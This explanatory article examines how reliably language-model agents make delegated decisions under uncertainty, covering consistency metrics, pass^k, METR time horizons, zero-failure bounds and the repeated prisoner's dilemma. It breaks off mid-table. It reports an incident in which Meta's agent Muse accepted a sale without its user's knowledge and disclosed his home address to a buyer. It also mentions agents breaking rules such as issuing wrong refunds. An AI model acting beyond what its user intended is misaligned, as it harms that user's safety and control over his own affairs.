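# How reliable AI agents are when they make decisions for a user under uncertainty

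## What is being delegated, and what makes the decision uncertain?

A growing number of people and companies let software built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, buy, sell, negotiate and invest for them. Most of these decisions are uncertain because their outcomes depend partly on luck and on how other people respond to what the software does. Computer scientists and economists study how well the software makes such decisions, mainly using games and simulations and occasionally real money.

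Suppose the owner of a used bicycle tells a program on Monday to sell it by Sunday evening for the best possible price, without checking back. The program writes the listing, answers messages, settles a price and arranges the pickup. The owner is the *user*, the person or organisation on whose behalf the program decides and who bears the result. The program is the *agent*, a language model that takes actions through tools or messages over several steps rather than only answering questions. *Delegation* means letting the agent make a decision without the user approving it first. Here, the owner has delegated the whole sale.

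Not everyone uses "agent" in this sense. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition, and even the large companies emphasize different things. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as models that direct their own processes and tool use. The paper treats agency as a matter of degree along five dimensions, including autonomy and adaptation. The bicycle seller has plenty of autonomy because the owner granted it, but one has to test whether it adapts.

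If the owner had asked a chatbot what price to set, he would have received advice. Bad advice would have harmed him only if he acted on it, and he could have looked at other listings first. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people rely on AI advisers, distinguishes advice from delegation by how much control the user keeps. An agent can also do part of the work, drawing up a shortlist and leaving the choice to a human, as *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026) describes for shopping and travel. According to that paper, full delegation suits decisions where the user can state his wishes in advance, can check the result and has little at stake, such as booking a nonstop return flight for under $500.

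*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) sets out four possible responses at each step for an agent that may consult its user: act, ask for permission, ask for missing information, or refuse. The bicycle's owner removed both options for asking by telling the agent not to check back. Losing them matters more when a step is hard to reverse. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, stresses reversibility: a user can throw away a drafted email but cannot recall one that the agent has sent. Accepting an offer, like sending an email, is hard to reverse.

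A sale in September 2026 shows how easily a user can delegate more than he means to. *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator, let Meta's agent Muse handle a listing on Facebook Marketplace. Without his knowledge, Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer arrived late at night, told him that Robb was there. *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, from the Czech technology site Smartmania, adds that Robb had chosen "Allow Always" when Muse asked whether it could message buyers, and had entered the pickup address in the message template himself. He still expected Muse to ask him before accepting any particular offer. But in a sale by chat, a seller can accept an offer just by sending a message, so permission to send messages came close to permission to sell.

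Meta had tried to define in advance when its agent, Muse, should ask the user before acting. *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (Axios, 2026) reports that users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period, and that Muse is supposed to seek approval for sensitive actions. Executives did not want it to ask about every small step, because people who face constant requests start approving them by reflex.

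Economists have long studied the principal-agent problem, which can arise when one party acts for another. They usually worry about the agent's motives. An estate agent, for example, may prefer a quick commission to a high price. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current AI agents arguably have no such hidden agenda, but may still pursue a badly specified goal. An AI agent told to "sell by Sunday" could take the first offer on Monday. Even an agent that understood its instructions perfectly would face uncertainty, because nobody knows on Monday what offers will come later in the week.

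### Five sources of uncertainty

In Stanford HAI's *Designing Decision-Making Algorithms in an Uncertain World* (2022), the engineer Mykel Kochenderfer lists four things a decision maker can be unsure of: the effects of its own actions, the state of the environment, the responses of others, and its model of how the world works. In the bicycle sale, the agent's model of the world is a problem mainly because the market can shift during the week. An agent built on a language model adds another source of uncertainty because it may not behave the same way twice.

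Some outcomes depend on chance. A buyer who would have paid $260 may or may not open the app on Saturday, and the agent could know everything about local demand and still be unable to predict which. Chance also affects what the agent observes. If a buyer agrees to come at six and doesn't appear, he may never have been serious, or his train may have broken down. Researchers call this chance variation *noise*. It makes a single action or observation a poor guide to what is really going on.

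Incomplete information is different because more effort can reduce it. The agent does not know what similar bicycles sold for last month, whether the gears slip, or how much the person writing to it will pay. It can look up the prices, but it can't ask the owner for permission to have the gears checked because he told it to leave him alone. Gathering information also takes time, and the sale has a deadline.

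Uncertainty also comes from other parties, who react to what the agent does. A buyer who learns that the bicycle must be sold by Sunday will offer less on Saturday night. *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (2026) uses the term "interaction uncertainty" for situations in which people, organisations or other AI agents respond strategically, so that each action changes the behaviour it was meant to exploit. An agent can therefore use past buyers' behaviour to predict the next buyer's only as long as its own conduct gives buyers no reason to change.

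A *changing environment*, also called non-stationary, is one whose underlying rules or probabilities shift over time. Suppose a nearby shop begins a clearance sale on Wednesday. The agent's estimate of demand was correct on Monday and is now wrong, but no one tells the agent. It has only indirect signs, such as a day without enquiries, which can also happen by chance. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the same combination in robots, which must act on noisy measurements in surroundings that may change in unanticipated ways.

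A drop in demand is hard to tell apart from a quiet spell in a normal market. Suppose a listing gets no enquiry on 30% of days in a normal market and on 60% of days after demand drops, with each day independent of the last. The probability of two silent days in a row is then 9% in a normal market and 36% after a drop. But if demand drops in only one week out of ten, two silent days still have about a 69% probability of coming from a normal market. Cutting the price after two silent days would therefore usually be unnecessary, but an agent that never cuts it will be left with the bicycle in the weeks when demand has fallen.

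The agent's own randomness is the source that users are least likely to think of. A language model usually produces its text by drawing each next word, or piece of a word, from a set of probabilities. Give it the same instruction and the same messages from the same buyer, and it may accept $200 on one attempt and ask for $230 on the next. Each complete attempt at a task or game is a *run*. The owner sees one run, and can't tell from it whether the agent would have done the same on most others. (How to measure that consistency is a question of its own.)

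Some of these sources have standard mathematical models. The basic one is the Markov decision process, which gives the probabilities of what comes next for every situation and action. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) explains that hiding part of the situation from the decision maker makes the process *partially observable*, and adding an adversary turns it into a stochastic game. Other versions cover cases where the probabilities are themselves uncertain. Many of the tests researchers give agents are small instances of these models. In the bicycle example, neither the owner nor his agent has a table of these probabilities.

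### Expected payoff, best response and adaptation

To compare two uncertain options, multiply each possible result by its probability and add up. The sum is the *expected payoff*. Imagine that on Thursday a buyer offers $200, and that the offer will lapse overnight. The agent can accept, or hold out for the weekend. It puts the chance of finding a buyer at $260 by Sunday at 70%; if none appears, a dealer will take the bicycle for $120. Holding out is then worth

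0.7 × $260 + 0.3 × $120 = $182 + $36 = $218,

which is $18 more than the offer in hand. No actual sale will ever bring $218. The figure is an average over many such Thursdays, which is also how *Sequential Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter on planning, justifies its use: the result of carrying out a plan once is unpredictable, but a good plan lowers the average cost if one carries it out many times.

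The answer depends heavily on the 70% estimate. Holding out is worth more than $200 on average only if the chance of the better buyer exceeds 57%. If the true chance is 50%, an agent that believes it is 70% will turn down $200 for something worth $190 on average, even though its arithmetic is correct.

Dollars may also be the wrong unit. If the owner needs $200 for rent on Sunday night, a 30% risk of ending up with $120 could matter far more to him than the chance of an extra $60. Decision theorists therefore replace money with *utility*, a number for how much each outcome is worth to the person, and Kochenderfer gives the resulting rule as choosing the action with the highest expected utility. The agent can follow this rule only if it knows about the rent. In most experiments the researcher fixes the payoff in points or money, so the agent doesn't have to find out what the user wants.

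When the result depends on what others do, the strategy that earns the most against their particular behaviour is called the *best response*. On Sunday evening, for example, one buyer is left at $200, and the only alternative is the dealer's $120. If this buyer always goes up to $230 after a refusal, the best response is to refuse once and then accept, but if he walks away after a refusal, it is to take the $200. No way of bargaining is best against every opponent, so a test of bargaining has to specify the opponent.

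The bicycle's owner will probably never meet his buyer again, but a shop whose agent sells to the same three dealers every week is in a *repeated game*, in which the same parties choose many times and can react to what happened before. In such a game, a concession affects later sales too. Dealers who notice that the agent always gives in on Sunday evening will stop making offers on Friday. Patience can also help, because a dealer who is treated fairly this week may treat the agent fairly the next. Researchers often run these games as *self-play*, in which every party is a copy of the same model. Self-play is cheap and easy to arrange, but the results describe how the model performs with copies of itself, and a user's agent will mostly deal with unfamiliar parties.

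*Adaptation* means changing strategy in a way that serves the user when incentives, evidence or other parties' behaviour change. An agent that raises its price after a week without replies has changed its strategy but has not adapted, because the change doesn't help the user. The opposite of adaptation is a *default strategy*, behaviour that stays nearly the same when incentives change. A default strategy can look excellent while conditions suit it. To tell the two apart, a researcher must change something, such as the stakes or the opponent, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes in response.

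### Why one outcome says so little

If the agent was right on Thursday that there was a 70% chance of a better buyer, refusing the offer was a good decision given what anybody could have known then. Three times in ten, though, nobody comes and the dealer pays $120. The owner then gets $80 less than the offer his agent refused, and he will probably be annoyed. An agent that holds out when the chance is only 40% has decided badly, because its expected payoff is $176, well below the $200 offer. It still sells for $260 four times in ten, and its user is delighted when it does.

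People find it hard to separate the quality of a decision from its outcome. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions, with the odds, and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician performed a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. In other experiments, a good outcome made people more willing to let the decision maker decide for them, which is the same judgement a user makes about an agent.

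The original experiment had only twenty students, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 people online and found a clear effect in the same direction, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. Among participants who said that outcomes should not count, the effect was still 0.64 standard deviations.

Baron and Hershey acknowledge that if the user does not know what the agent knew, a bad result is some reason to suspect a bad decision. In the bicycle example, suppose the owner thinks he is equally likely to have the agent that holds out at 70% or the one that holds out at 40%. After a sale at $260, the probability that he has the better agent rises from 50% to 64%. After a sale at $120, it falls to 33%. Either way he should remain quite unsure, and he would need to see a series of similar sales to tell which agent he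 has.

The agent's own randomness adds to the problem. Even an owner who could read the full record of the sale and confirm that refusing the $200 was right would have learned about only one decision in one run. The same agent might have accepted the offer in another run. Reliability depends on how the agent decides across many runs and situations, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* accordingly holds that decision quality must be judged statistically when chance is involved.

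### What games, simulations and field trials can show

Games and small learning tasks are useful because they have a known right answer. The researcher sets the payoffs and probabilities, or programs the opponent, and can then calculate the best response and score the decision itself, regardless of how luck affects the outcome. Researchers can also easily repeat a game many times and change one feature while holding the others fixed, which a test of adaptation requires. However, a game typically states its rules in a paragraph and allows a few moves, whereas much of an agent's work in a real bicycle sale is finding out what the options are. Famous games also appear often in the text used to train language models, so a model may give the textbook answer without being able to work out a new one.

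Simulated tasks are longer and richer. An agent might run an imaginary shop for months, ordering stock as customer demand drifts, so that an early mistake can do damage much later. These tasks usually have no known best strategy, so researchers compare an agent's final balance with that of other agents, a human or a simple rule. The designer programs the customers and suppliers or has another language model play them, and real ones may be more stubborn or more dishonest. Long runs also cost more, so researchers tend to do fewer of them.

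A *field trial* is a test in which agents act for real people, with real goods or money. It includes all five sources of uncertainty in their natural proportions, along with events that no designer would have thought of, such as a stranger at the door at night. But each sale happens only once, so a researcher cannot see what the same buyer would have done if the agent had accepted. The closest substitute is to assign different agents to users at random and compare the average results. Trials with real people are also rarely large enough for luck to average out, though giving many users comparable goods to trade on the same day helps.

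## How is reliability measured, and how many runs does it take?

Tests of agents usually report an average success rate, the share of runs that succeed. Two agents with the same average can still differ greatly in reliability. Suppose a bicycle shop tests two agents on 100 practice sales, running each sale five times, and each agent succeeds in 80% of its runs. The steady agent always succeeds on the same 80 sales and fails on the other 20. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of succeeding on every sale. Once the shop knows where the steady agent fails, perhaps whenever a buyer wants delivery, it can give those sales to a person. It can't do this with the erratic agent, because any sale might fail.

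*Outcome consistency* measures this difference. It is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. The steady agent therefore scores 1, and the erratic agent scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. The formula is based on the chance that two runs of the same task end the same way, which is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% for the erratic agent. Doubling that chance and subtracting 1 gives 0.36, a scale on which a coin-flipping agent scores 0.

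The shop could also measure the share of sales on which an agent succeeds in all five runs. That share is 80% for the steady agent and about 33% (0.8⁵) for the erratic one.

### Succeeding every time

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", which is the share of tasks that an agent solves in all of k runs. The paper presents a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline. Programmers were already using a similar-looking measure, pass@k, for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That measure suits computer code because a programmer can test ten attempts automatically and keep one that works, whereas a user who delegates a sale gets one attempt and must accept the result.

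To estimate pass^k, run each task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate for that task is the chance that k runs drawn at random from the n were all successes:

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With six successes in eight runs, pass^2 comes to 15/28, or 54%. Squaring the success rate of 6/8 would give 56%, and that shortcut overstates pass^2 on average. The last step is to average over tasks.

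GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single try but only 25% on all eight tries, according to results cited in *Beyond pass@1* (2026). If it had had a 61% chance of solving every task on each try, it would have solved only about 2% (0.61⁸) of them all eight times. It did better than that because it solved some tasks nearly every time.

Newer models still score much lower when they have to solve the same task in every run. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* tested 18 models on routine business tasks. The top model, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, solved 52% of them in all five runs. Toloka sells data and testing to AI developers and ran this test itself, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

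A user may need an agent to succeed on far more than five runs in a row. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time and handles one sale a week has about a 59% chance of going a year without a failure.

Both measures need a yes-or-no verdict on each run, but many tasks don't produce one. Selling a bicycle, for example, might bring in $260 or $190. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark that grades runs on a scale, counts a score of 0.75 or more as a pass. Its ranking of models by pass^3 hardly changes if the pass mark moves to 0.70 or 0.80. At 0.90, the new ranking's Kendall correlation with the original falls to 0.74, where 1 means an identical order. A user with strict standards may therefore need a different agent from the top-ranked one.

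Many published results can't show whether an agent is consistent. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), researchers often report only the average success rate, too often from a single run, and rarely state how many runs they did.

### The four dimensions of Rabanser and colleagues

Pass^k covers only part of what a user might mean by reliable. Engineers who certify aircraft or nuclear plants also ask how a system copes with disturbances, whether they can foresee its failures, and how much damage a failure does. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) drew on this engineering practice in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* to divide agent reliability into four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They measure these with twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1.

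*Consistency* measures whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. Outcome consistency makes up a third of the score. Another third depends on how similar the agent's actions are from run to run, in both type and order. The rest depends on how much its use of resources (money, time and calls to other software) varies. Rabanser and colleagues divide the standard deviation for each resource by its mean, average these ratios and take exp(−average). If the ratios average 0.5, the agent gets exp(−0.5), or 0.61, for this part of the score.

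*Robustness* asks how well performance holds up when conditions change:

robustness = accuracy under the change / accuracy without it, capped at 1.

Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's success rate after a change in conditions by its original success rate. An agent that solves 80% of tasks as originally worded and 60% after rewording scores 0.75. They average three such ratios, for reworded requests, tools that fail, and data that arrives in a new format, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00".

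*Predictability* asks whether the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to its success. After each task the agent gives its confidence c as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The score is

predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)².

The Brier score measures how close an agent's stated confidence is to the outcome, and is reversed here so that higher is better. An agent that is 90% confident loses 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The score rewards *calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual success rate, and *discrimination*, which means giving higher confidence to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail.

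*Safety* here has a narrow meaning. It covers how often the agent breaks a rule, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check, and how bad the breach is:

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of violations),

with a severity of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high.

The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide rare but severe violations. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still get an excellent score. They treat safety as a hard constraint instead, so good scores elsewhere cannot make up for any decline in it.

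Even the separate safety score can hide what a user most needs to know, because it multiplies the frequency of violations by their severity. A score of 0.96 could mean that 4% of tasks involve a violation of the highest severity, or that 16% involve a minor one. A shop might reasonably accept the second agent but not the first.

### What 15 models scored

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. They also used 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, excluding the remaining 24 because other researchers had found errors in them.

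Every model attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where they could. That should make a model choose the most likely word each time, but results still vary because of rounding in the hardware and the way servers group requests. For the robustness tests, the researchers had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations, and introduced faults into 20% of tool calls.

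Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low to modest in all cases, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on it. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run. Agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them.

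Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well but differed widely in how they handled reworded requests. This is surprising, because a human assistant would find reworded requests much easier to deal with than failing tools or changed formats. Recent models broke fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

*Agent*, the Princeton group's online profile of GPT-5.5, one of the newest models in the set, gives two blocks of results. The weaker block is probably for GAIA, but this is inferred from the general finding that models are less consistent there.

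| GPT-5.5 | GAIA (inferred) | τ-bench (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.8% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Overall reliability | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Safety (outside the average) | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Overall reliability rises slowly partly because robustness, which makes up a third of the score, is already close to its maximum. The slow progress in consistency is better evidence that reliability lags behind accuracy.

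### Objections to the metrics

Reliability needs its own measure because two agents that sometimes fail can have the same accuracy even if one is consistent and the other erratic. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent capable enough never to fail wouldn't need a separate measure, but point out that current models are far from that. They also concede that users don't always want consistency. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time isn't much use, so they suggest that users drop or reweight any measure that doesn't suit their purpose.

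A more serious problem is that the metrics depend more on accuracy than Rabanser and colleagues claim. If the erratic agent improves from an 80% to a 95% chance on every sale, its outcome consistency rises from 0.36 to 0.81, although it is still as likely to fail on one sale as on another. Predictability has the same weakness. An agent that reported 79.5% confidence after every task, and was right 79.5% of the time, would score 0.84 even though its answers did not distinguish the tasks it failed from the ones it got right. GPT-5.5 also scores 0.84 on what appears to be τ-bench.

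Five runs per task is also rather few. An agent with a true 50% chance on every task should have an outcome consistency of 0, but with five runs it will score 0.2 on average, because five coin flips can't split evenly. The erratic agent would score about 0.49 instead of 0.36. The accuracy figures are uncertain too, because there are only 26 τ-bench tasks. For a steady agent with 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, and running the same tasks more times would not reduce it.

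Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that they used only one software setup for each benchmark, that a language model judged the safety violations, and that setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. Readers found a mistake in the outcome consistency calculation in an early preprint, so figures quoted from that version may not match the final ones.

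When an agent makes decisions under uncertainty, its results can also differ between runs because of luck. GAIA has fixed answers and τ-bench has a correct final database state, so a different result on either means that the agent did something different. In a real sale, it may not. The agent in the bicycle example correctly turns down $200 because it has a 70% chance of finding a better buyer. If it makes this choice every time, and a sale at $260 counts as success, its outcome consistency is (2 × 0.7 − 1)² = 0.16, which is worse than the erratic agent's even though its decisions are perfectly consistent. Where chance affects the outcome, a tester should therefore measure consistency by whether the agent makes the same decision in the same situation.

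### Task length and the demand for reliability

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures reliability by how long a task an agent can handle, using the *time horizon* it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and have an agent attempt the same ones. The agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which they predict it will succeed half the time. At the 80% horizon, they predict it will succeed four times in five. The agent itself usually spends much less time on a task than people do.

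The calculation fits an S-shaped curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. If h is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls, then the horizon for any success rate p is

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

At p = 0.5 the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is h. At p = 0.8 the bracket equals 1/4, so the horizon is shorter than h, and a shallower curve shortens it further.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026. Its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, so raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cuts the task length by a factor of about ten. On the same curve, the 90% horizon would be about 18 minutes and the 99% horizon about 20 seconds.

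The 20-second figure is too uncertain to take literally. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running list of results, that it doesn't report a 99% horizon because this would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the answer. The curve also fits short tasks badly. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that should be very easy, and these failures flatten the whole curve. When METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed, the model's 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and its 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours, which shrank the gap between them from a factor of ten to a little over four. The general result holds in all of METR's alternative calculations, but the exact factor changes.

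The chance of success can also vary between tasks of the same length, so an 80% horizon of 70 minutes doesn't mean that each 70-minute task has an 80% chance of success. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that were between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would pass all six of six runs less than 2% of the time, so GPT-5 was more consistent on individual tasks than its average suggests. A user who knew which tasks it always completes could delegate them with some confidence, but can't tell from the time horizon which tasks those are.

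The 50% and 80% thresholds are both arbitrary, and people fail at long tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing agents with the humans in METR's data and finding the task length up to which the agent succeeds more often. That length doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The measure relies on human success rates that METR itself plays down, but a comparison with humans is the right kind for a user who would otherwise hire someone. METR's tasks are also cleaner than most real work, with clear instructions, automatic scoring and no bargaining.

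### How much a clean record proves

Imagine now that the shop's agent has completed n test sales without a failure. Its true failure rate, q, may still be above zero. If runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − q)ⁿ. The shop can ask how high q could be before such a clean record becomes surprising, say less than 5% likely. Setting the chance equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives

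(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so

q ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With no failures in n runs, the shop can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than one in twenty tests of n runs would show no failures.

| Runs without a failure | Exact upper bound on the failure rate | 3/n |
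|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

An agent that solves a task five times out of five could still fail it almost half the time. To show that the failure rate is below 1%, the shop needs about 300 runs without a failure. One failure in those 300 runs would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

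Surgeons have the same problem when they try a new operation on a small group and no patient has a complication. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical reminder for doctors, says it is premature, even irresponsible, to declare an operation the method of choice based on one such study.

The bound leaves out everything the tester knew beforehand. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue for including that knowledge through a Bayesian calculation. The calculation starts from a probability for each possible failure rate, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. They warn against using a prior meant to express ignorance, because there is more than one such prior and the estimate depends on which is chosen. After ten clean runs, for instance, a prior that treats all failure rates as equally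 likely gives an average estimate of 8.3%, while the Jeffreys prior, another common "neutral" choice, gives 4.5%. A shop that has already seen an earlier version of the agent fail on one sale in ten should use that knowledge, and ten clean runs should not reassure it much.

Comparing two agents also takes many runs. If one agent succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%, it takes about 200 independent runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In some strategic games, it takes about 150 runs to tell models apart.

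How the shop divides its runs among sales also matters. Suppose it can do 500 runs. Running 500 different sales once each gives the best estimate of the average success rate. For the steady agent, the standard error (the typical size of the error) is then 1.8 percentage points, compared with 4 points for 100 sales run five times each, because repeating a sale that always ends the same way adds no information. But with one run per sale, the shop can't tell the steady agent from the erratic one. A sensible test would use many different sales and repeat some of them.

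### When the bound fails

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, lists the conditions for the rule of three: independent events, two possible outcomes and a constant probability. Agents can easily violate the conditions of independence and constant probability.

Suppose the marketplace displays prices one day in twenty in a format the agent always misreads, and the agent never fails on other days. Its long-run failure rate is 5%. If the shop does all 300 test runs on a single day, it has a 95% chance of seeing no failures and concluding that the rate is below 1%. Runs on the same day all have the same outcome, so the 300 runs count as only one observation. Running every test with the same simulated buyer or the same wording of the instructions creates the same problem.

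*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives a way to detect this kind of hidden condition. When runs share one, pass^k is at least as high as the average success rate raised to the power k, and usually higher. In the example, the agent succeeds in all five same-day runs 95% of the time, whereas independent runs with the same average would all succeed 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the time. A large gap between the two figures suggests that the runs are not independent. Differences in difficulty between tasks also produce a gap, as they did for GPT-4o, so the tester should look at repeated runs of one task, grouped by day or by whatever else they might share.

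Even independent runs only measure reliability on the kind of task they sample. If 2% of real buyers are swindlers and the agent always falls for them, it will fail on at least 2% of real sales, however many clean runs it completes with honest simulated buyers. Rabanser and colleagues see this as a basic obstacle to giving agents a failure rate. In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. Estimating that probability requires knowing what the system will face, but an agent may face any website, message or request. It also requires agreement on what counts as failure, which is harder to reach when an agent can get the right result by breaking a rule. The obstacle is smaller for a narrow job. A shop can test its agent on a random sample of last year's enquiries, which will be reasonably representative of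 next month's buyers as long as they don't learn how the agent bargains.

Finally, the agent itself may change. Companies update their models frequently, and Rabanser and colleagues note that a model update or a small edit to the agent's instructions can change its reliability in ways that don't show up in its accuracy. Strictly speaking, the count of clean runs restarts after every such change.

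The shop can at least check whether an update made a difference by running the same sales before and after it. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does this by marking each task as consistently solved or not and applying McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks whose result changed. Suppose that 12 sales became consistently successful after the update and 3 stopped being consistently successful. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time, so the update probably helped overall. The shop should still examine the three sales that its agent no longer completes consistently.

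## Do agents cope with mistakes and changing partners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma?

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The repeated version is the standard model of cooperation between parties who keep meeting.

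Suppose the bicycle shop's agent trades with a dealer's agent every week. Each can deal honestly (cooperate) or cheat (defect), for example by hiding a fault or paying too little. Most researchers use these points:

| | Dealer cooperates | Dealer defects |
|---|---|---|
| Shop cooperates | 3 each | shop 0, dealer 5 |
| Shop defects | shop 5, dealer 0 | 1 each |

In a single trade, the shop does best by defecting whatever the dealer does. It gets 5 points instead of 3 if the dealer cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the dealer defects. But if both players reason this way, they get 1 point each instead of 3. When they trade every week, defecting today can lose the shop points later, so the best response depends on the dealer. The shop should defect against a dealer who always defects, but cooperate with one who retaliates.

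Several simple strategies come up throughout this research:

- *Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. It did best in the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980.
- *Generous tit-for-tat* does the same, but sometimes cooperates after a defection.
- *Win-stay lose-shift* repeats its last move if that move earned 3 or 5 points, and switches if it earned 0 or 1.
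- *Grim trigger* cooperates until the partner defects once, then defects for the rest of the game.
- *Forgiver* defects only when the partner has just cheated it, and cooperates after every other outcome, including mutual defection.

### What a single mistake does

Two tit-for-tat players who never make mistakes earn 3 points each in every round. Now suppose the shop's agent cheats once by accident, perhaps by sending the wrong invoice. The next week the dealer's agent retaliates, while the shop's agent copies the dealer's last honest move and cooperates. The week after that, they swap roles. They keep taking turns to cheat each other until another mistake happens. The new mistake is as likely to leave both defecting as to restore cooperation, and only a further mistake can get them out of mutual defection. In the long run, the pair spends a quarter of its time in each cell of the table,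 so each player averages

(3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25.

Rarer random mistakes delay the decline in average payoff but don't change the long-run average. If chance flips 1% of moves, the average payoff is still 2.90 in round ten but falls to 2.38 by round 100, so a ten-round test would miss most of the decline.

Forgiveness repairs it, but too much forgiveness invites cheating. Suppose a player forgives each defection with probability g. A partner who cheats once and then returns to cooperating gains 2 points at first (5 instead of 3). In the next round the partner loses 3 points (0 instead of 3) unless the player forgives. Cheating once therefore doesn't pay as long as

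3 × (1 − g) ≥ 2, or g ≤ 1/3.

A partner who cheats in every round earns 5 when forgiven and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 4g on average. That is no better than the 3 points from cooperating as long as g is at most 1/2. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's formula, from their work on generous tit-for-tat in 1992, combines the two limits:

g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

Here T is the payoff for cheating a cooperator (5), R for mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1) and S for being cheated (0). The formula gives 1/3, so a player can forgive up to one defection in three without making it profitable to cheat.

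The next table gives long-run points per round. The first two columns of numbers show each strategy playing a copy of itself with 1% or 10% of moves flipped at random. The last two show it playing a partner who always defects, in a game without mistakes.

| Strategy | Copy, 1% flips | Copy, 10% flips | Against a permanent cheater | What the cheater earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
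| Generous tit-for-tat (1/3) | 2.97 | 2.74 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2.95 | 2.60 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Forgiver | 2.74 | 2.65 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
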